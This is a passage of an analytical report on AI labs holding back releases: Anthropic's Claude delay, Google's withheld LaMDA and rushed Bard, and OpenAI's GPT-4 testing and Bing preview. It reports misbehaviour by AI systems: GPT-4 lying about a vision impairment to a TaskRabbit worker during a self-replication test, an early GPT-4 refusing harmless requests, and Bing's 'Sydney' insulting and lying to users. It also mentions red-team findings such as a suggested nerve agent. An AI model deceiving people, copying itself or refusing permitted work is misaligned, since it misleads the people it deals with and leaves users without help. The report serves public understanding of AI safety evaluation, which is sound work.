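| Reducible costs | Pays at first but can earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

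Imbrie and colleagues treated Claude's delay as an instalment cost, which they described as a fixed cost that the sender of a signal cannot offset over time. Each month Anthropic waited, it gave up revenue it might have earned. They thought Anthropic wanted to promote better industry norms, not to recover the money later through a larger market share, and that the sacrifice made its commitment to safety more believable.

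The classification is debatable because Anthropic's motive doesn't determine whether it could recover the cost. If the trust Amodei gained from the delay attracted employees and customers, Anthropic earned back part of what it lost, and the delay was closer to a reducible cost.

The signal was also visible to few people while Anthropic was holding Claude back. The public knew nothing of the delay until Anthropic described it in March 2023, when the delay was ending. OpenAI heard about Claude earlier and reacted as if to a threat. The delay could improve Anthropic's reputation afterwards, but preventing the race would have required reassuring OpenAI at the time, which it could not do.

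If holding back a model costs a company *c* and the resulting trust is worth *b*, a company that cares only about profit will also hold back whenever *b* is greater than *c*, so outsiders can't tell it from a company that cares about safety. Patell and Guest raise a version of this problem for governments, in which an aggressive state may act with restraint for a while if it expects to gain enough later. Claude's delay is convincing evidence of Anthropic's intentions only if the company expected the delay to cost more than the resulting trust was worth. Amodei's description of the cost supports that reading, but he gave it years after the event.

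### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 system card

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner contrasted Claude's delay with the system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks liked the card. But the three thought it had worked less well as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it.

*Decoding Intentions* did not accuse OpenAI of planning this. Other customers were already using GPT-3.5, and the paper suggested that this was why OpenAI saw no need for detailed safety tests before putting it into a chatbot. But the launch alarmed other technology companies, some of which sped up or bypassed their own safety reviews. The paper said the result looked strikingly like the "race to the bottom" that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI's message was further damaged by copyright complaints,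 criticism of its data labellers' working conditions, and users getting around its safety controls. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concluded more generally that not every signal is intentional.

According to the study, Anthropic delayed Claude until another company had released a similar product, and so showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to encourage. Anthropic did hold back and OpenAI did rush, but Reuters reported that OpenAI rushed partly because it had heard about the model Anthropic was holding back. OpenAI is still responsible for the launch, since it could have ignored the rumour or tested its product for longer. Anthropic's part was smaller and less flattering than the study suggested, because it had built a model that frightened a competitor and had failed to keep it secret.

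### Altman's quarrel with Toner

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study appeared. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times in November 2023 that Altman had emailed colleagues to say he had reprimanded her for it. He thought the study criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising its biggest rival, and considered it dangerous at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the study as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to judge what AI developers intend.

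Senior figures at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave the board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing New Yorker reporting, Altman spoke to directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted that his approach had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

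On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever's support, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Directors then briefly spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under Amodei's leadership. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

OpenAI's board had been arguing for more than a year and could not agree on who should fill its empty seats, so it would be wrong to conclude that Altman lost his job over Claude. Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought the study was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority and let him appoint allies. Robison (2023) reported Toner's statement that the directors had not acted to slow OpenAI's work, and Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 she accused Altman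 of repeated dishonesty. Still, the email is useful evidence about the value of restraint, because it shows that Altman thought an unfavourable comparison with Anthropic could do OpenAI real harm, even in a study that few people had read. If he was right, Anthropic gained a benefit from the delay that would not appear in its revenue.

### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier?

Anthropic launched Claude after ChatGPT, and its next model, Claude 2, was weaker than GPT-4. Some people in the AI safety community took this as a policy of building frontier models for research but releasing only second-best ones, and advancing publicly only after a competitor had. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as a frontier model, these people accused it of breaking its word. Critics say that its leaders had repeatedly given early investors, employees and others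 the impression that it would not push the frontier.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never made such a promise. They say its staff talked about thinking carefully before a release, but made clear that these were general thoughts about strategy. Some people who had followed the company since its founding said they had never heard of such a commitment before Claude 3. One critic answered that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the idea was widespread in 2022, but the defenders disputed what the employee had meant.

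Anthropic's published position supports its defenders on the narrow question of whether it promised to let others go first. In *Core views*, the company said that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It planned to commit to developing models above a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. That plan set a condition on how Anthropic would advance but included no such promise. However, private conversations can create expectations that a company's publications do not, and several people independently remember leaving with the same impression.

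The vagueness benefited Anthropic, because a written promise would have constrained it by letting anyone check its next release against the text. An informal understanding earned it some of the same goodwill and left it free to change course. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on that kind of understanding.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, PC Gamer reported. Kaplan said it hadn't seemed sensible to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2022 Anthropic had held back alone in the hope of preventing a race, but with the race under way it argued that holding back alone could make things worse. These positions are compatible,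 because waiting before a race starts may have more effect than dropping out of one, and pausing development is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a release. Later in 2026 Anthropic did restrict access to one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Patell and Guest call a related difficulty the type shift problem. A signal may reveal what the sender wants today, but the people in charge can change, and so can their aims. Anthropic has tried to guard against a change in who controls the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who want faster releases would struggle to force them. The structure does less to stop the founders from changing their own minds, and some of their early allies believe they have. Nolan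 (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

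## Google's caution with LaMDA, 2020 to 2023

Google kept a series of chatbots private for more than three years, compared with less than a year for Anthropic's first chatbot, even though Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind them. Google described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but the public could not talk freely to a Google chatbot until Bard opened in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT. Unlike Anthropic, Google also had a search business to protect. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a good chatbot might give people less reason to search.

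### Meena and the AI Principles

Meena grew out of a side project that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began around 2018. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) described a test in which people held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second measure was needed because a reply like "I don't know" makes sense in almost any conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for a typical person.

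Judges were supposed to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but neither measure covered whether a reply was offensive or harmful. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a demo to outside researchers because it still had to address safety and bias, though it might publish the trained model within months. Meena's team wanted some kind of release, even a limited one like GPT-2's, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told the newspaper that they thought Meena fell short of the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness.

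Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military drone contract. As restated in Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), they commit the company to avoiding unfair bias and to making its AI "appropriately cautious", but neither clause sets a threshold for approval. Google's leaders could have interpreted them strictly enough to block any language model of the time or loosely enough to approve most of them, so the decision on Meena depended on how cautious those leaders felt in 2020.

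Nemade has also given more commercial reasons. On a podcast quoted in the essay *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, he said that executives feared embarrassing or dangerous answers, that the chatbot fell far below the quality they expected of search, and that they doubted people wanted a chatbot at all. They misjudged the market, and that last doubt would have delayed even a perfectly safe product.

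### LaMDA and the Test Kitchen

Noam Shazeer joined De Freitas. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the neural network design behind most modern language models. The team gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In the accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, Google warned that such models could repeat bias, hateful speech and misleading information.

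*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explained how Google tried to reduce those risks. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. For each turn, the model generated several possible replies and scored each one. The system discarded those that scored too low for safety, then chose the most sensible, specific and interesting of the rest. The model also sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrote its reply to fit the results.

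One first draft credited the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne with inspiring the painter Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibition. The search found nothing to support this, so the final reply mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead.

Even with this step, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, but the rate was a problem for a company of Google's size. Google Assistant, its voice assistant, had more than 500 million monthly users. If each had asked LaMDA one factual question a month, and it had done as well as in the test, about 134 million answers a month would have had no support. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far from human performance on safety and factual support, and that this was not its final version. Google's delay was therefore partly due to LaMDA being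 unfinished.

Shazeer and De Freitas thought the chatbot was ready for outsiders and pressed Google to give researchers access, build it into Assistant and offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not allow the demo, at least once citing the company's safety and fairness standards. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with imitations of famous figures and stock characters.

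Others at Google shared their frustration. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of Google's AI lab DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". According to ITPro, he recalled that probably half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who said LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business.

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the model was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. He is not a neutral source, because Google fired him later that year for publishing his conversations with LaMDA. But a dispute over whether the model was sentient would have made any launch harder.

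In August 2022 Google began letting some outsiders try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described the app as offering guided demos to small groups of US Android users. They could name a place and explore it in imagination, turn a goal into a list of tasks, or talk about dogs. In a post quoted in *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022), Google stressed that the demos were not finished products.

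The app restricted what people could do with the model as well as who could use it. This made embarrassing answers less likely, but it also kept Google from learning what people would do with an open chatbot. ChatGPT's early users used it to write computer code, poems and parodies of the Bible, which were all outside the scope of a guided demo about dogs.

### What Pichai and Dean told staff

Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI material "without any controls". *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) compares that remark with what OpenAI did next.

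In December 2022, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, since Google had had LaMDA for a while. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces much of CNBC's report on the executives' answers. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the company had similar technology but a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively.

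Dean also said the technology was not yet good enough for a broad launch. Accuracy mattered most in products like search, he said, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered in others. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* cited the precedent of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, users had it expressing sympathy for Hitler.

### How much of the caution was about safety?

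Giving wrong answers is easy to confuse with losing reputation, because the first can lead to the second. False medical advice harms people who follow it, but it can also badly damage Google's reputation even if nobody is hurt. Dean's comparison with a start-up was mainly about reputation, since a start-up's false answer is just as false, although people might be more likely to believe one from Google.

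The reported answers did not mention advertising income, a motive that comes from journalists and former staff. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that years of controversy had made executives wary that a public demo might harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, which supplied most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* described a related worry, that chatbots would summarise websites and leave publishers with fewer visitors. Pesce goes furthest in *And Then There Were Two*, writing that DeepMind had a working chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it for fear of disrupting search. This is an essayist's assertion, but it is consistent with Suleyman's recollection.

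Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's launch is better evidence of why it held LaMDA back than anyone's recollection. The launch did not make LaMDA more accurate, so if safety principles alone had been holding it back, little should have changed, except that a second chatbot may add less harm than the first. But the launch immediately weakened Google's other reasons for waiting. The public was getting used to chatbots that made things up, so an embarrassing answer would hurt Google less, and keeping LaMDA private no longer protected Google's search business.

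Google would gain by releasing a chatbot first only if the new income exceeded the cost of the chatbot's mistakes plus the search advertising it lost. Once a rival's chatbot is taking those searches anyway, Google loses the advertising whether or not it releases, so the income only has to exceed the cost of the mistakes. With invented values of 3 for the income, 2 for the mistakes and 4 for the lost advertising, Google loses 3 by releasing first, but once a rival has released, it is better off by 1 if it releases too. A start-up with no search business has no advertising to lose, so it gains 1 by releasing first.

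Fear of losing search revenue doesn't fully explain Google's caution. Executives who doubted that people wanted chatbots are unlikely to have expected one to threaten search. Google also publicly cited safety and bias as its reasons for withholding Meena in January 2020, well before it had to explain why ChatGPT came out first. The early refusals therefore look more like sincere caution than the later ones do. The episode counts as release restraint because Google could have released something, but it is weak evidence that Google would sacrifice revenue for safety, since waiting also protected its main source of income for most of those three years.

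### The code red

Pichai declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In an article that Khaleej Times carried in January 2023, The New York Times described a slide presentation it had seen on Google's plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for strategy meetings, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Through a fast-track process called "Green Lane", Google pushed the staff who checked fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. It also wanted its AI teams to find ways to review their own work, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

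The presentation still listed accuracy and safety as priorities for a search chatbot. For other products, Google set a lower standard and would try to curb hateful or false output rather than prevent it. Google was speeding up its reviews even though its own analysis had found that its tools for detecting hateful, sexual or violent content were less accurate than OpenAI's, going by the figures OpenAI reported.

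*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, drew on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. They said the company's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if it was called an "experiment". In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products still needed to score 100% on child safety, but a fairness score of 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for a launch.

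Staff who tested Bard found that its tips for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," one employee wrote in February 2023, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. The next month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Google launched it anyway. People familiar with the matter said Gennai had overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards.

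Judging by the slides and the dates, ChatGPT almost certainly caused these changes. But the review system that Google loosened was already fairly weak. Two employees said reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and Google had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, during a dispute that began in 2020. Google disputes that it fired Gebru. Meta, which owns Facebook, also faced pressure, with employees circulating memos that called for faster approval of AI products (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

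Some of the new attitude lasted into 2025. In April of that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to the public, but Google had not published the safety report that was supposed to accompany it. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of Google's promises to governments.

### Keeping research secret

Google became more secretive about research as it became less cautious with products. In February 2023 Dean told staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* explained that, under the new policy, researchers could publish a paper only after Google had had the chance to use the findings in products.

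By 2025 DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer work today, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). OpenAI had built ChatGPT on that work, so Google had good commercial reasons to delay papers. The policy may slow rivals more than keeping LaMDA private did. It also prevents outside researchers from checking or building on the findings. In TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the AI company Iris.ai warned that the policy would stifle innovation.

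### Bard's bad start

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A promotional video showed Bard making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet then lost $100 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2023). That was roughly 8% of its value in December.

The $100 billion loss resulted more directly from Google's haste than from its caution, although it is often the first figure people mention when they discuss what caution cost the company. Microsoft's preview contained errors too. One employee told Pichai that the launch looked like a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", according to CNBC's account of a staff meeting, cited in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023). Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said at the same meeting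 that Bard was "not search", although he admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it that way. If Google had tested a chatbot in public during 2022, labelled as an experiment, it might have made the same mistake when few investors were watching.

By April 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, while Bard was still less widely available. Google had lost the first months of a new market to OpenAI, which had a small fraction of Google's staff.

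### The return of Shazeer and De Freitas

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer and De Freitas back, for about $2.7 billion according to the Wall Street Journal. That is the closest thing to a dollar figure for what Google's caution cost, because the two had told colleagues they were leaving Google out of frustration at not being able to release their chatbot.

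The payment overstates Google's loss because it also bought a licence and the services of other Character.AI staff, but understates it by leaving out what the pair might have done for Google in the almost three years they were away. Google could easily afford the deal, which came to about five days of its search revenue that year. Google also lost researchers for reasons other than its caution. Several left after the dispute with Gebru and Mitchell, and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, quit in February 2023 over what he saw as a refusal to face ethical problems, as the company was speeding up.

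### Search kept growing

The day after ChatGPT appeared, Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, wrote that Google might be "only a year or two away from total disruption" because AI would eliminate the search results page, where Google made most of its money. Alphabet's annual reports do not show such a disruption in its search revenue.

| Year | Search revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $149 billion | |
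| 2022 | $162 billion | 9% |
| 2023 | $175 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | about $225 billion | 13% |

Growth dipped slightly in the year after ChatGPT's launch and then sped up. Google may still have lost some business, since search might have grown even faster without ChatGPT, but a serious loss seems unlikely given two years of 13% growth. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, argued in early 2023 that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. Google had its own chatbot by the time the technology had improved.

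### Gemini's catch-up

Google later moved Bard from LaMDA to newer models and renamed it Gemini, after one family of them. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro took first place on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers from two models. By April 2026 Gemini had 650 million monthly users, according to Bouchard (2026), who added that Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" of his own about Google. ChatGPT was probably still well ahead, since Altman had claimed 800 million weekly users for it in October 2025 and a monthly count would be higher.

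Investors also changed their minds about Alphabet, whose shares lagged behind those of other AI companies until April 2025, then more than doubled. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Gemini in Siri, and Alphabet's value reached $4 trillion for the first time, according to an article reposted by prajapatigautam325 (2026). That is more than three times its value when staff asked Pichai about the missed opportunity.

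Google's position has not been secure since then. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on stalled models and missed deadlines at DeepMind, quoting an unnamed engineer who described "a big internal debacle". These troubles came more than three years after Bard opened, so the delay in releasing LaMDA is very unlikely to have caused them.

### How close was Google to launching?

Pichai has since said that Google was not far behind OpenAI. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, he credited OpenAI with going first but said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. In an April 2026 podcast, he described the LaMDA that Lemoine had talked to as an early version of ChatGPT. He said that in some other universe Google probably shipped it about nine months later, as quoted in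 The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.

If Pichai was counting from Lemoine's claims in mid-2022, his nine months would have ended in early 2023, about when Bard opened. In that case ChatGPT hardly changed Google's launch date, and the code red mainly affected how much checking came first. But Dean told staff in December 2022 that the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch, which is hard to reconcile with Pichai's account. The account also suits a chief executive, because it makes Google look unlucky rather than wrong about its market. Google did plan to release a third version of AI Test Kitchen in May 2023, so it was at least moving towards wider access. It could plausibly have opened a chatbot to the public by the middle of that year, but nothing in the reporting shows that it had set a date.

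### Which losses lasted

Alphabet has more than recovered the market value it lost over Bard, search income never fell, and Shazeer and De Freitas came back. The longest-lasting loss was the lead in consumer chatbots, which OpenAI used to win hundreds of millions of users and investment from Microsoft. Three years later, Google still had fewer users than OpenAI, even though people rated its model as highly as any.

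Google could recover because it had enormous income from search, its own data centres and products that already reached billions of people. Those advantages had also made waiting look safe. A start-up that held back a chatbot for three years would probably have run out of money long before it could rehire the staff who left.

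## GPT-4's months of testing before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, in August 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude and a week before Google opened Bard. OpenAI used the months in between to test GPT-4's safety and to turn it into a usable product. It also released ChatGPT during that time, and it let Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine five weeks before GPT-4's release. Journalists have since compared OpenAI's later, shorter safety tests with this period, although safety testing was only part of the work.

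### Six, seven or eight months

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that training ended in August 2022 and that OpenAI had been preparing for the launch since early that month, which makes the wait just over seven months. But it also states that OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". That figure is eight months in the 15 March 2023 version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card.

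According to a footnote to the six-month figure, some safety work, such as tests of earlier versions of the model, had begun sooner. The eight-month figure probably includes August and March as whole months. The six-month figure matches the length of the outside testing described in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023). By "training" OpenAI evidently meant pretraining, because it continued to fine-tune GPT-4 afterwards.

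| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes pretraining GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a limited preview of Bing, running on GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI staff try to break the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

### What OpenAI did with the time

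The red team included more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They tested early versions with few safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. In a safer demonstration, a tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching papers, molecules and suppliers, and it found purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug. In a later edition of the system card, OpenAI added that the tester had ordered one and received it at home, although the supplier had asked for a university address.

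Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the testers, many of whom thought the assessment was rigorous. Those working on national security found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, still found stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions, and more invented names and numbers in Farsi than in English.

Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If that pay was typical, 50 experts worked 500 to 2,000 hours and cost OpenAI between $50,000 and $200,000. One full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the experts' work can't explain why the process took months. Most of the time must have gone into acting on their findings and testing again.

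OpenAI made GPT-4 safer mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then trained GPT-4 by rewarding answers that the second model scored highly. GPT-4 still gave unwanted answers where the instructions to trainers had been vague, and it also began refusing harmless requests.

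To correct both faults, OpenAI added a reward based on written rules. A copy of GPT-4 sorted each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or an acceptable one. GPT-4 earned this reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into very similar harmless ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell the two apart.

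GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden material 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, it produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Those figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, so they don't isolate what the extra months achieved. A GPT-4 released in October might already have beaten GPT-3.5 on some of them. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is a better measure. OpenAI's work against false answers raised GPT-4's accuracy on it from 30% in an earlier version to around 60%. For harmful requests, OpenAI compared the early and launch versions mainly through individual examples that it admitted selecting.

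The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then studied whether this system could use a little money and a rented server to earn more money and copy itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one task, though, it claimed to have a vision impairment and got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

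ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. It also could not fine-tune the model for the task, as someone determined to misuse it might. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launch version, but released GPT-4 without this testing. Either seven months was not long enough to finish it, or OpenAI did not think the result was worth waiting for.

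### How much of the wait was a delay?

Much of this work would have been necessary for any launch. The pretrained model did as well as the finished one on multiple-choice exams, so most of GPT-4's ability was there in August. But it was so awkward to use that even expert red-teamers struggled to elicit revealing behaviour, so OpenAI gave them a fine-tuned version instead. Some of the later work on that version served customers as much as safety. The early version lectured a user who asked where to find cheap cigarettes, while the launch version suggested shops.

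Testing also appears not to have decided the release date. Before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's managers at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the Reuters investigation. GPT-4 came out that month. The test results may have been ready by then by coincidence, or OpenAI may have planned the tests to fit the date.

On the other hand, OpenAI could work faster when it wanted to. It prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks, using a model that business customers already had. If it had treated GPT-4 the same way, it could probably have launched a rougher version by the end of 2022. GPT-4's testing also involved nuclear experts and a check of whether the model could copy itself, neither of which was part of an ordinary product launch at the time.

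Microsoft's preview showed that a version of GPT-4 was good enough for members of the public by 7 February, so OpenAI held back its own release for at least five weeks longer than it had to. The deliberate delay was at most the full seven months, assuming OpenAI could have sold the raw model in August. If fine-tuning and preparing the servers would have taken until the end of December anyway, it was about ten weeks.

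### Acceleration risk

OpenAI delayed GPT-4 to make it safer, but also because it worried about how the release would affect other developers. In the system card, it wrote that "one of the reasons" for its six months of work was "acceleration risk", which it defined as the risk that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. Even a perfectly safe model could carry this risk if its success persuaded competitors to rush out unsafe ones.

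To estimate the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's in 2020. A separate OpenAI study found that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

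OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, which would have postponed GPT-4 until September 2023. The GPT-4 system card does not state how large an effect the forecasters expected or why OpenAI went ahead. It does explain that OpenAI doubted the value of quiet publicity because recent launches had shown that it had limited effect when a product made new abilities easy to use. OpenAI was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced as only a research preview. GPT-4's promotional video featured two senior Microsoft executives, according to GeekWire.

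OpenAI may have had a sound reason for rejecting the forecasts. It called its method experimental, and a forecast that delay would help a little doesn't prove that it would help enough to justify waiting. Still, the forecasters' advice had no visible effect on the launch. OpenAI was unusually open in publishing advice it had paid for, but following that advice would have been a more costly signal.

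Two other choices may have slowed competitors more. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety, although in 2019 it had published a paper on how it built GPT-2. It also held back GPT-4's ability to interpret images from most users until autumn 2023. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) describes earlier access for selected users, including Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and began working with OpenAI on an image-describing assistant that March.

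OpenAI undid any calming effect that holding back GPT-4 had on the race when it released ChatGPT almost four months into the wait. Within weeks, Google had declared a code red. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the resulting competition toxic and "a race to the bottom". CSET's study found that ChatGPT also overshadowed GPT-4's system card.

### GPT-4 inside Bing

Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models as an investor. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot had been using an early version for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). The preview was open to a limited number of people, including journalists, and Bing's behaviour made news around the world. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Its replies to other users included insults, lies and sulking.

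Some users in India had apparently come across Sydney months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the acceleration forecasts, later said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft's 2022 trial there had used the unreleased GPT-4, NZ Herald reported. Microsoft had reportedly not obtained approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider launch.

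Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, "initially denied those claims", in wording reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2024), and said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. But a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey supports Kokotajlo's version. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on an excerpt from the book, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, and told it that the safety committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4 when the committee had approved only one. Microsoft probably did test some version of GPT-4 on the public in 2022, though it is unclear how many people saw it.

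Microsoft defended its preparations for the February preview to the British government in 2023. It said that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4, that several rounds of red-teaming had preceded the preview, and that it had opened Bing in steps so that it could fix problems early. It also limited the number of replies in a conversation to keep the chatbot from drifting. These precautions were sensible, but Microsoft evidently did not predict how Sydney would behave in long conversations with strangers.

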